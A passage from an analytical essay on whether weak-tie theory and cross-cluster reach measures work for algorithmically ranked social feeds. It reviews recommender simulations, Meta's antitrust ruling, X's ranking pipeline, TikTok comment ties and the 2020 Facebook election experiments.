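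However, the exact figures are unreliable. Yoshida also reports that the accuracy-only recommender's lists covered 14 clusters on average. If 95.6 of the 100 people come from one cluster, only four or five people are left to represent the other 13, so the two numbers cannot both be right. Two other methods in the comparison have identical values on every measure of diversity. The test had no live users, and Yoshida's estimate of how far the method reduces polarisation again assumes that people accept every suggestion.

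### When suggestions change the network

All these tests of accuracy and cluster crossing treat the network as fixed apart from one batch of new links. On a working platform, new contacts change what people see, which changes whom they follow next and what the recommender learns. Simulations can follow this loop over many rounds.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) asked whether the timing of a recommender's launch matters on a young platform. They simulated 100 users who posted, read posts and followed one another over 50 steps. Users were more likely to follow people with similar interests. The recommender suggested posts and retrained every five steps on what users had done.

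Starting recommendations at step 40 instead of step 10 made the network about 10 per cent less tightly knit, measured by how often two contacts of the same person also know each other. Content was 9 per cent more diverse, and engagement differed by less than 8 per cent. Koley and Digrajkar attribute 58 per cent of the effect on the network to bridges that users had formed between clusters before recommendations began. The recommender tended to leave these bridges in place.

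This fits Granovetter's view that bridging ties need somewhere to form, but part of it has a simpler explanation. The late starters had only 10 steps with the recommender, compared with 40 for the early starters. The simulated networks took about 80 steps to settle, so the late starters might have caught up if the runs had been longer. The effect also shrank to 6 per cent with 5,000 users, and with 10,000 it was no longer statistically significant.

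*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates opinions as well as ties. Each of its 500 users holds an opinion between −1 and 1 and moves towards the posts they see, if those posts are not too far from their own view. Users sometimes unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with. The paper compares recommenders that pick posts at random, from people who share contacts with the user, or by closeness to the user's opinion.

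When users changed their opinions and their contacts at similar rates, recommending by opinion tended to split the network before opinions had moved far apart. If real platforms behave this way, measuring who is connected to whom could give an earlier warning than surveying opinions.

When the network split first and nobody could repost, users nearly always ended in agreement. With reposting, a substantial share of these runs ended in separate camps. Reposts carry posts beyond the author's followers, so a count of exposures might well show posts crossing between groups. But reposts also put disagreeable posts in front of users who had been content with the people they followed, and who then unfollowed more often. Wide circulation could thus contribute to a more divided network later. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the model against a real platform.

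Two other simulations gave different results for suggesting friends of friends. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) let simulated users replace a contact with someone who shared their opinion. The network broke into more pieces and ended up more polarised when the replacement had to be a friend of a friend than when it could be anyone. In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Franco, Couto and Vasconcelos (2026) found that when users strongly preferred people who agreed with them, adding a slight preference for people with similar contacts could prevent the network from breaking up and favour moderate opinions.

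The two results are compatible. A friend of a friend may hold a different view, so giving some weight to shared contacts can keep people with different opinions connected. But if users accept only people who agree with them, limiting the choice to friends of friends makes their circles smaller. A recommender's effect on the network depends on what users do with its suggestions, so the same rule could raise cross-cluster reach on one platform and lower it on another.

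### A little ranking and a lot

The simulations so far compare one kind of recommender with another. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, instead vary how much of the feed a recommender controls. They model the mix of topics that a user sees as:

h = ρu + (1 − ρ)n

Here n is the mix of topics that comes through the accounts a user follows, u is the mix the algorithm would choose based on the user's past retweets, and ρ is the algorithm's share of the feed. Each user retweets a small fraction of what they see. Those retweets reach the user's followers and update the algorithm's estimate of what the user likes.

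Wang and Chang ran the model with 18,076 users and real posts by members of the US Congress, sorted into 21 topics. They measured the entropy of the topics each user retweeted, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no algorithm, the average was 0.57. It peaked at 0.61 when the algorithm supplied about 12 per cent of the feed, returned to its starting level at about 35 per cent, and fell to 0.36 when the algorithm supplied everything. Differences between users were smallest when the algorithm supplied about 10 per cent of the feed.

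Adding algorithmic recommendations to posts from followed accounts can raise diversity at first, because the two sources cover different topics. Suppose 80% of the posts from accounts a farmer follows are about farming and 20% are about music, while the algorithm, based on his retweets, would choose 10% farming and 90% music. A feed drawn equally from both is 45% farming and 55% music, more even than either source alone. If both sources had the same mix of topics, combining them would not raise diversity.

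Such mismatches are common in the model because it starts with random preferences and a network in which people do not seek out others who share their interests. Wang and Chang expect a more realistic network to move the peak. The general lesson, that a second source can widen a feed until it crowds out the first, is more believable than the 12 per cent figure.

Wang and Chang also compared the model with what the same users retweeted between 2014 and 2018. Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016. Average entropy, this time not rescaled to a maximum of 1, rose from 0.839 in 2014 to 1.310 in 2017 and then levelled off. The model matched this pattern only when the algorithm's share climbed to about 50 per cent by 2018. Wang and Chang had set the share to zero for 2014 and 2015, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the ranked timeline from that of the 2016 election.

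A bigger problem is that the average number of retweets per user rose from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018, and someone who retweets 13 posts cannot cover 21 topics. Wang and Chang derive an approximate correction, which lowers expected entropy by (21 − 1)/2 divided by the number of retweets. Applied to the two averages, it implies that the extra retweets alone would have raised entropy by about 0.5, slightly more than the whole observed rise. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but the records give little reason to think that ranking widened what people shared. They also don't include what Twitter showed these users or which clusters the posts reached.

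## Where does the analogy break when ranking decides who sees what?

Granovetter wrote about news that people hear from people they know, but much of what people now see on large platforms comes from strangers. The best public figures on that share come from an antitrust case against Meta. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of keeping a monopoly over apps for sharing with friends and family, partly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, and his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) draws on Meta's own records of what Americans look at in its apps.

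### How much of the feed comes from friends

| Measure | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app spent viewing friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of posts in the main feed | under 15% | 5% |
| The same share on another count, which may include posts that friends reshared | 25% | – |

The first row covers the whole app, including short videos and disappearing posts, while the others cover only the main feed. None of the rows gives the share of connected content, which also includes posts from newspapers or singers the user follows, so 17 per cent does not mean that the other 83 per cent comes from strangers. But the court found that even the main feeds now show mostly unconnected content. Reels, the short videos that take up most of the time Americans spend on Instagram, are all unconnected. In the two years to January 2025, the share of time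 spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

The FTC has appealed. On 20 August 2026, Meta asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's news feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's. These figures are lower than 17 and 7 per cent, but they match the trial's figures for posts in the feed, so they are not evidence of a further fall.

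The FTC argues from volumes instead of shares. According to its *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025), Americans still view over a billion posts from friends and family on Meta's platforms each day, and more than a hundred million Americans post there each month. The FTC also considered Meta's definition of friends' content too narrow. It argued that Meta had added strangers' videos on top of its main business, much as a town's only supermarket might start selling pet food and still be the only place to buy groceries. It also blamed Meta for investing too little in friends' posts, an argument that Boasberg said "makes no sense", according to Lima-Strong's *Key Excerpts* (2025).

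The number of friends' posts in a feed can hold steady while their share falls. Someone who sees 30 posts from friends a day may see as many as ever, but if the feed adds 170 posts from other accounts, the friends' share drops to 15 per cent. Friends can still pass on news if the number holds steady, but a theory of ties explains less of what the person sees as the share falls.

Some of the court's reasons for the shift concern weak ties. Friend lists have filled up with people users once knew, such as a casual friend from college or someone they met at a party, and the court found that their posts interest users less than the videos a recommender can now find. People also post less in public and send more private messages, because they would rather chat with a group of close friends than announce something to 1,000 acquaintances. Instagram staff complained of running out of friends' posts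 to show.

Huang, Yuan and Ji found that weak ties brought more novelty when people broadcast articles to all their friends, but not when they sent them privately. This is awkward for weak-tie theory because broadcasts to friends are now declining, and counts of what feeds show exclude private messages.

### How a stranger's post gets in

The version of its code that X released on 15 May 2026 shows how a post can reach someone with no tie to its author. Suppose Ed, one of the farmers, posts a video about mending a water pump. Beth, one of the nurses, does not follow him, and the shortest path between them runs through Ann and Dan, who sing in the same choir. The video could reach Beth as follows.

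1. Beth opens her feed. One program collects recent posts from the accounts she follows, which do not include Ed's.
2. Another program searches posts from the whole platform. It turns Beth's past activity into a list of numbers and each post into another list, then picks the posts whose numbers are closest to hers. Beth has been watching repair videos, so it picks Ed's.
3. Filters remove posts that Beth has already seen, posts that are too old and posts by people she has blocked or muted.
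4. The system scores all the remaining posts together, using a ranking model's predictions of what Beth would do with each.
5. The system adjusts the scores of unconnected posts. Ed's video still scores high enough to appear.

Neither Ann nor Dan has seen the video, and Ed did not choose Beth. According to a HackerNoon copy of X's description, the company has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules. The ranking model instead learns from users' past behaviour which posts to favour.

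Ties still affect the first step, when the recommender selects candidate posts to rank. If Ann follows Dan, his posts about the price of animal feed become candidates even if they are unlike anything she has liked. A stranger's post usually has to resemble posts she has engaged with to become a candidate. Dan's posts may still rank too low for Ann to see.

This fits the WeChat experiment, in which articles from contacts were slightly more often new to the user than those the algorithm chose. Each article from a contact would also have added more to the variety of what the user had read, by 0.0016 to 0.0021 on an entropy scale. Huang and colleagues suggest that contacts bring in their own varied interests, while an algorithm fits its choices to one person. The difference is real but very small, so on this evidence following people is at best a minor protection against narrowing.

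### When exposure comes before the tie

In Granovetter's theory, two people have a tie before news travels between them. On TikTok the order is often reversed. People spend more than 70 per cent of their time there on a feed that an algorithm fills according to their interests. Two strangers may start talking in the comments under a video that the algorithm has shown to both.

In *Tied In on TikTok*, Bickham, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such meetings turn into lasting relationships. They collected 43,040 videos about eating disorders, with more than 560,000 comments, and 37,530 other videos for comparison. They measured tie strength by the number of comments two users had exchanged. Most pairs had exchanged only one, but a few had exchanged hundreds. The more comments a pair exchanged, the more positive they tended to be, especially under the videos about eating disorders.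 Pairs whose first exchange was positive usually stayed positive, and pairs that began badly rarely became mostly positive.

So people can form close ties in a feed that mostly ignores whom they know. Repeated contact may not be what made them friendlier, since people who get on are also more likely to keep talking. The typical pair is a bigger problem for the theory, because one comment under a stranger's video is hardly more than the nod between neighbours that Granovetter did not count as a tie. By his definition, most of these pairs have no tie, weak or strong. Because Bickham and colleagues found the videos by searching for keywords, their data can show that people who comment on the same subject form ties, but not whether those ties join different clusters.

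A platform can create a tie by suggesting that two people connect, or it can show one person's posts to the other without connecting them. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulation. Language models played 100 users who discussed remote work for 200 steps. At each step one user wrote a post, and everyone who received it could change their opinion, measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

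One version of the recommendations added 200 permanent links before the discussion began, giving each user four more contacts on average. The other left the network alone and showed each post to four extra people. Both versions made opinions more spread out. The final variance of opinions was 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Part of the rise came from people receiving more posts. When the researchers stopped each run at the same total number of exposures, the variance was 0.68 or 0.69 with added links and 0.68 or 0.72 with added exposures.

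The simulation leaves out too much of what a tie does to show that ties make no difference. Simulated users could not reshare posts, so a new contact could not pass on news from anyone else. Users also forgot every post they had read. And the recommenders favoured people who were already close in the network, or close in both network and opinion, so the simulation is weak evidence about posts that reach distant strangers.

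Even so, added links may have reinforced people's views more often than added exposures did. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues counted how often someone read a post they already agreed with and became more extreme. With exposures held equal, this happened 116 to 128 times on average with added links and 97 to 105 times with added exposures, compared with 89 times with no recommendations. Runs of the same version varied by 20 or more, so this difference is only suggestive.

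### Who sets the traffic on a tie

When two users have a tie, the recommender influences both how much news passes through it and how strong it looks to a researcher who counts likes and comments. Suppose Ann follows Dan but seldom reacts to his posts. The recommender gives his next posts low scores, so she sees fewer of them and reacts even less. A few months later, the researcher would record a weak tie, although Ann and Dan still meet at choir every week.

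A feed like this could also produce Granovetter's pattern, in which weak ties bring novelty, even if tie strength had no effect on what anyone passed on. People react less to posts unlike what they usually read, so the contacts who post such things would come to look like weak ties, and the posts that did get through from them would be unusually novel. Researchers can avoid this by measuring tie strength from contact outside the feed, such as phone calls, or from contact before the ranking began.

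Burt's version of the theory, which is based on position, has a related problem. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* compared six ways of ranking posts for 1,000 simulated users over 30 days. The users posted, commented and reacted at random, so any difference in who was seen came from the ranking rule and the network. When the system ranked all posts on the platform by popularity, an author's number of contacts made little difference. A few posts dominated the feeds, and more than two-thirds of authors never appeared in any.

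In another version, up to 60 per cent of each feed came from followed accounts, still ranked by popularity. Almost every author reached somebody, and 74.3 per cent of posts appeared in at least one feed, compared with 1.8 per cent when posts were selected by popularity alone. Compared with a chronological feed built the same way, the popularity ranking most helped authors with the most contacts, raising the share of all users they reached by up to 40 percentage points.

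In the simulation, a person's place in the network mattered much more when the feed drew its candidate posts from that network. This is a limited test of Burt's idea, because having many contacts is different from connecting separate groups, and the simulation did not count the clusters that posts reached. The protective effect of the follower network also disappeared in larger simulations of up to 10,000 users, which is discouraging for platforms with hundreds of millions.

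### Clusters that the feed made

Bickham and colleagues note that other scholars describe TikTok's communities as "interest clusters", short-lived groups whose members have seen the same content. Clusters identified from what people were shown partly reflect what the recommender selected, as with the angling and baking videos earlier.

For example, take a larger version of the town, with 100 nurses and 100 farmers. Half of each group are football fans and the other half are gardeners. In January the feed shows every post to equal numbers of all four kinds of people. By June it divides audiences either by job, sending each post only to nurses or only to farmers, or by hobby, sending each post only to football fans or only to gardeners. The table gives cross-cluster reach in June, with a random audience as the baseline.

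| What the June feed does | Clusters fixed in January, by job | Clusters redrawn from June viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Separates nurses from farmers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separates football fans from gardeners | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second feed, the football fans and the gardeners no longer see any of the same posts. The feed still gets a perfect score with the January clusters, because every post reaches as many nurses as farmers. Redrawing the clusters reveals the new division, but the analyst is then comparing January's groups with different groups in June.

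Redrawn clusters can also show a division where there is none. Even if a feed picks viewers at random, some people will happen to see several of the same posts. Clustering software may group those people together, and the posts will then look confined to that group. An analyst can check for this by drawing the clusters from half the posts and measuring the reach of the other half. If the overlap was due to chance, the second half will spread evenly across the clusters.

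This check cannot show whether users or the recommender caused a real division. If gardeners see only gardening posts, both halves will show it, whether the gardeners asked for those posts or the recommender kept pushing them. Clusters based on jobs, languages or home towns avoid most of the recommender's influence but miss divisions along other lines. Follows made before the study are a compromise, but they may still partly reflect past recommendations, since people follow accounts they find in their feeds or in the platform's suggestions.

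If a recommender has separated football fans and gardeners into clusters, a study of sorting should report those clusters as a finding. It could compare how well viewing history predicts what a person will see in January and in June, without scoring anyone's posts for reach.

### Crossing without cost or a recommendation

Keeping up with people at choir takes Ann time, which limits how many acquaintances she can have. She also has to think of Dan when she hears something he might want to know. She passes news from the nurses to the farmers only when she judges it worth sharing.

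X can show Ed's video to Beth, or to 10,000 other strangers, with no extra effort from Ed. The video reaches Beth because a model predicted that she would react in some way, perhaps only by pausing as she scrolls. Reach across clusters is therefore weaker evidence of a post's value in a recommended feed than in a network of acquaintances, and it is much easier to produce in bulk.

Granovetter's rumour may die out as people tire of repeating it. In a recommended feed, the ranking rule largely determines when a post fades. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* simulated feeds in which each post could appear for 36 hours. When the system ranked all posts by popularity, the correlation between a post's early reactions and its later exposure reached 0.98 within two hours. The reactions were random, so luck in the first two hours almost entirely determined how often feeds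 would show a post. The correlation peaked at about 0.77 when followed accounts supplied part of the feed.

A recommended post also usually arrives without an endorsement from anyone the reader knows, much like the leaflets in Granovetter's account. The WeChat experiment gives some idea of how much this matters, because only one of the two groups that saw contacts' articles also saw the contacts' endorsements. Overall, the odds of a click were about half as high for unfamiliar subjects as for familiar ones. Endorsements improved the odds for an unfamiliar article, relative to a familiar one, by 3.5 per cent, while letting the algorithm pick the articles, without endorsements, improved them by 9.8 per cent.

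For clicks, a well-chosen article more than made up for the missing endorsement. But a click takes a second and requires no trust. Granovetter wanted to know whether people would join a campaign, a decision the WeChat users didn't face. The test of novelty was also lenient. Users had clicked on only 12.5 articles on average in the month before the experiment, so for someone with 12 clicks, at least 48 of the 60 subjects counted as new.

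### Paths that change overnight

Friendships usually form and fade over months or years, so a map of who knows whom stays useful for a while, and Granovetter could propose deleting one tie from it to see what happened. But a platform can change many paths in a day.

In the original town of seven people, deleting the choir tie between Ann and Dan adds a total of 10 steps to the shortest paths between all pairs. Suppose the feed starts showing Beth and Ed each other's posts, and both pass on the news in them as they would from a friend. Deleting the choir tie then adds only 4 steps, because news can take the new route. If the platform changes its ranking and the posts stop appearing, the figure returns to 10. The importance of the choir tie can therefore change with the ranking, even when nobody in the town gains or loses a friend.

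Whole platforms can disappear in the same way. Lima-Strong reports from the ruling that when a federal ban briefly took TikTok offline in the United States, people turned mainly to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. They could still find their friends there, but people who knew each other only from the comments under TikTok videos would have lost their path to each other.

Someone measuring reach therefore has to repeat the measurement often and record which version of the recommender was running. X's release of May 2026, for instance, added ways of finding candidate posts, so a measurement from April may not hold in June, even if users follow the same accounts.

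Sudden changes are easier to study, however, because people rarely change their friends or interests overnight. If reach drops on the day a platform changes its ranking, the new ranking is a likely cause. The analyst would still have to rule out a big news event that day as the cause, preferably by comparing users who got the new ranking with users who did not.

### The recommender as the bridge

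A defender of cross-cluster reach can accept most of these objections and stop relying on ties, because reach is calculated from clusters and exposures, not from who knows whom. When a recommender shows a farmer's post to a nurse, it occupies the position between groups that Burt emphasised. On this view, the recommender is the bridge, and the aim is to measure how much it carries between clusters.

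This makes the measure usable on TikTok, and for the unconnected posts that now fill much of Facebook and Instagram. It also adapts Granovetter's deletion test, with the analyst removing the recommendations instead of a tie. Suppose 90 per cent of the exposures Ed gets from his followers are in one cluster and 10 per cent are in another, which gives an effective number of 1.38 clusters. With recommendations switched on, the split across four clusters is 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, and the effective number more than doubles to 2.97. For another author, the recommender might narrow the spread by finding thousands more viewers in the cluster that already follows them.

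An analyst could also draw the network that the recommendations imply, with an arrow from each author to everyone whose feed showed the author's posts. This network looks like a social one but works differently. If one arrow runs from Ed to Beth and another from Beth to Carol, Ed's video reaches Carol along this path only if Beth passes it on, because the second arrow represents Beth's own posts. Counting steps along the arrows, as Granovetter did with ties, would therefore greatly overstate how far news can travel. The arrows also run one way, so Beth may know a lot about Ed even though he has never heard of her.

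Dropping the ties also removes the argument that bridges should be weak, which depended on close friends having friends in common. But posts that bridge groups may still be weak matches when a recommender pairs people with posts by similarity. Suppose a single number describes tastes, with all the nurses at 0 and all the farmers at 10, and each post has a number too. A post at 2 suits the nurses but is 8 away from the farmers, and no post is less than 5 away from both. A post that reaches both groups must therefore be a fairly poor match for at least one of them, and a system that shows the closest matches first will tend to leave it out.

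Under this rule, a weak match would take the place of the weak tie. Real systems represent each person with many numbers, and some measure closeness in ways that do not follow the rule exactly. But the rule fits the trade-off that Sanz-Cruzado and Castells found, in which suggestions that crossed more clusters were less accurate.

But the recommender can cross clusters more easily by finding people on the other side who already share the interest. Beth got Ed's video because she had been watching repair videos. The post's cross-cluster reach went up because it went from a farmer to a nurse, but Beth saw one more video of a kind she already watched. In Granovetter's theory, crossing matters because an acquaintance in another group is likely to bring news. When a recommender picks posts for their similarity to what someone has already liked, crossing no longer makes news likely. Cross-cluster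 reach could therefore rise for every post on a platform while each person saw a narrower range of posts.

The size of this problem depends on how the analyst defines the clusters. If the analyst groups people by what they watch, a post that crosses between clusters is more likely to be new to its viewers, but the recommender has influenced what they watch and therefore the clusters. Clusters based on job or home town depend less on the recommender, but a crossing is then weaker evidence that viewers saw something new. To show that a crossing post showed someone something new, the analyst needs a record of what that person had seen before.

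## What do deployed feeds do to exposure across groups?

Platforms keep records of what each person has seen, but outside researchers can seldom use them. The biggest exception was a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, which Meta ran with a group of academics. Other researchers have worked without a platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feeds. Most of these studies divide people into liberals and conservatives, so they test for sorting between two political clusters and would miss sorting along other lines.

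### What people could see, did see and engaged with

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, studied links to political news among 208 million American users. They compared three audiences for each link: the potential audience, whose feeds could have shown it; the exposed audience, whose feeds did show it; and the engaged audience, who then reacted to it. The potential audience already reflects people's friends and the Pages and groups they follow, so a difference between the potential and exposed audiences comes mainly from ranking.

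To measure sorting, they used an index that Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had developed in 2011 for news outlets:

segregation = Σⱼ (Cⱼ/C) × cⱼ − Σⱼ (Lⱼ/L) × cⱼ

Here Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the numbers of conservatives and liberals who saw link j, C and L are the totals over all links, and cⱼ is the conservative share of the link's audience. The first sum is the average conservative share for the links conservatives see, and the second is the same average for the links liberals see. The index is 0 if both groups see the same links in the same proportions and 1 if they have no links in common.

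Suppose 90 conservatives and 10 liberals watch one video, and 10 conservatives and 90 liberals watch another. The first sum is 0.82 and the second is 0.18, so segregation is 0.64. Each video reaches an effective 1.38 clusters out of 2, which gives a cross-cluster reach of 0.69 if the baseline is an equal split. The index and average reach measure the same separation, and one generally rises as the other falls, so the Facebook study comes closest to a working audit of sorting on a live platform.

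González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was high and rose from potential to exposed to engaged audiences. Far more links had almost exclusively conservative viewers than almost exclusively liberal ones, according to the research team's summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). Of the widely posted political links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97 per cent had more conservative than liberal viewers, though such links made up a very small share of the total.

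### A dispute over what counts as one item

In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Solomon Messing, who had worked at Facebook until January 2020, disputed the claim that ranking had increased segregation. He objected that the result depended on treating a whole website as one item. If the two videos above are on the same site, the site has 100 conservative and 100 liberal viewers, so its segregation is 0, even though few people watch the other side's video. When González-Bailón and colleagues treated each page as a separate item, segregation was much higher, but ranking made no meaningful difference to it overall.

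Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) suggests a possible reason for the discrepancy. Links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit may do badly in Facebook's ranking. Ranking would then remove links that look moderate when the analyst averages partisanship across a whole site, even if the linked pages are as partisan as the ones that stay.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the page-level average hides two opposite changes: ranking increased segregation for links posted by users and Pages, and greatly reduced it for links posted in groups. They added that after ranking, more links had audiences almost entirely on one political side, especially the right. They called the increase for users and Pages substantial, whereas Messing called it a trace.

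Both sides accept most of the figures, and the page-level ones deserve more weight because people see pages, not whole websites. Those figures show that Facebook's ranking in 2020 sorted some posts more and others less, with little change in total. Average cross-cluster reach would also have barely changed, so an analyst would have had to calculate it separately for users, Pages and groups to see these differences.

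An average can also hide a shift in one direction. Messing interprets the 2020 data as showing that ranking gave both liberals and conservatives more liberal content than their contacts had posted, so conservatives saw more from the other side and liberals saw less. These changes could cancel out in an average of reach, but comparing each cluster with the baseline would reveal them.

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) used an earlier version of the stage-by-stage design in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, following links for 10.1 million users over six months. They concluded that people's friendships and clicks filtered out more opposing content than ranking did. The sample covered only the small minority of users who had stated their politics on Facebook, and only links that users had posted themselves. Critics also objected that Facebook suggests friends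 and so partly shapes a person's network. Messing now accepts that the study neglected this.

The same objection applies to the 2020 data, as both sides acknowledge. If Facebook's suggestions had already led conservatives and liberals to join different groups, the potential audience would be segregated before ranking. The design also works poorly for unconnected content, because a feed could show almost any stranger's post to almost anyone, so the potential audience for such a post is close to the whole platform. González-Bailón and Lazer note that Facebook has added purely algorithmic recommendations since 2020.

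### Same outlet, different article

Even a page-by-page count doesn't measure what the pages contain. If a newspaper for conservatives and a newspaper for liberals print the same agency report, the count shows their readers as fully separated.

Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the slant of articles directly from their content. They trained a language model on 3,033 articles that experts had rated from very left-wing to very right-wing, then used it to score about a million articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 70 per cent of the variation in slant was within outlets, so a liberal and a conservative can both read the *New York Times* but read columnists with opposing views.

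Braghieri and colleagues combined these scores with Facebook's counts of who saw and clicked on each article. The average article that Republicans read on Facebook was to the right of the average article that Democrats read, by 89 per cent of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. On an index from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.16, but it fell to 0.10 when every article received its outlet's average score. Earlier studies that scored only outlets would have understated the difference.

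The articles in people's feeds already accounted for 83 per cent of the gap in clicks. This suggests a smaller role for clicking than the 2015 study did, but it does not isolate the effect of ranking, because exposure also depends on friends and followed Pages. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that the gap in exposure would still be at least 60 per cent as large if feeds simply reflected what friends shared. They also found that extreme articles were four times as likely as moderate ones to circulate widely.

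In a separate panel of web users, reading that began on social media, including Facebook, was only slightly more polarised than reading that began on a news outlet's homepage. People who went straight to a homepage were divided almost entirely by which outlets they read, while people who came through social media were also divided by which articles they read within the same outlet. A measure of reach that counted articles would detect both kinds of separation, but one that counted outlets would miss the separation within an outlet.

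### Turning the ranking off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months from 24 September 2020. This tested how people behave with a different feed, which comparing audiences before and after ranking cannot show. The Facebook part involved about 23,000 people. The table shows how their feeds changed, according to the project's summary.

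| Content in the chronological feed, compared with the ranked one | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil content | −43% | No decrease |

Volunteers with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. The chronological group spent 37 per cent more time than the average monthly user, and the ranked group spent 73 per cent more. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

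The results on exposure across political lines are harder to interpret. Facebook users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. Messing infers that with ranking, people saw more from both their own side and the other side, and less from the middle. He adds that for political content alone, ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources. González-Bailón and Lazer say the same experiment showed that ranking increased like-minded posts by more than it reduced posts from the other side.

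Ranking might have reduced cross-cluster reach on either account. Posts from sources with mixed audiences tend to have high reach, and the ranked feed showed fewer of them. But a conservative whose ranked feed contained more liberal posts would have seen a wider political range. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show whether ranking narrows exposure. It also compared the two feeds over the same period and did not track whether either narrowed over the years.

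### The emergency changes of 2020

Meta also changed the ranked feed during the experiment, when it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues should have reported this change, because they were comparing the chronological feed with the ranked one.

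In a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the entire fall and were in force throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have had about 22 per cent less without them. By this rough calculation, ranking still reduced untrustworthy content, but by about half as much as Guess and colleagues reported.

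The calculation is only a guide, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency measures came partway through the experiment. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that another ranking system might have given different results. The effect of the emergency measures on reach across groups is unknown, since the public does not know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did. An auditor measuring reach that autumn could have mistaken the effect of a temporary rule for a lasting property of the feed.

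### Removing reshared posts

In another experiment from the same project, Facebook removed reshared posts from volunteers' feeds. This experiment is closer to Granovetter's subject because people pass these posts on to one another. The proportion of political content fell by nearly 20 per cent and that of political news by more than half, while content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 per cent. The volunteers knew less about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

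Granovetter's theory would predict this loss of knowledge if reshares carry news to people who would not otherwise hear it. But the experiment removed reshares from both close friends and acquaintances, so it cannot show whose reshares mattered more. The experiment would have been a good opportunity to measure cross-cluster reach, since removing reshares should make posts depend more on their authors' own followers.

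### Showing less from one's own side

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, changed political exposure more directly. They first examined what American adults saw on Facebook between June and September 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from friends, Pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7 per cent from the other side. Only 20.6 per cent of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side, though that is still tens of millions of Americans.

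In the experiment, Facebook lowered the rank of all content from like-minded sources, political or not, for a random half of 23,377 volunteers. The change lasted from 24 September to 23 December.

| Source of the content people saw | Usual ranked feed | Feed with like-minded sources ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| Own political side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

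Sources in the middle replaced more of the lost content than sources on the other side did. Facebook's feed in 2020 drew mostly on accounts that people already followed, so their connections limited how much ranking could promote sources on the other side.

A cross-cluster measure would have detected this change. If we leave out sources in the middle and assume two equal-sized political groups, partisan sources reached an effective 1.81 clusters in the usual feed and 1.98 in the altered one, out of a maximum of 2. These figures pool all the sources on each side, so they show the direction of the change better than the reach of a typical post. The measure also has to be calculated separately for the two experimental groups, because fewer than 12,000 people had the altered feed, too few to affect a post's total audience on a platform with 231 million monthly American users.

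Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly, so it would have revealed almost nothing about the change in exposure. Clicks were hard to interpret. People with the altered feed engaged less with like-minded sources overall because they saw less of their content, but they were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. They also saw more posts from the other side but were less likely to engage with each one.

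Their attitudes hardly changed. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight main measures, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The emergency measures are a smaller problem here than in the chronological experiment, because both groups had ranked feeds, but they still make autumn 2020 an unusual period to generalise from.

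Critics question how much the null results establish. Messing cites a review by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who argued that the 2020 experiments were too noisy to detect small effects that might build up over time. Nyhan and colleagues note that a three-month experiment cannot undo or reveal the effects of years on Facebook, and that showing people more from their own side might do harm even if showing them less does little good. The experiment is strong evidence against a quick effect on attitudes, but it does not rule out slower ones.

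### What engagement ranking amplifies

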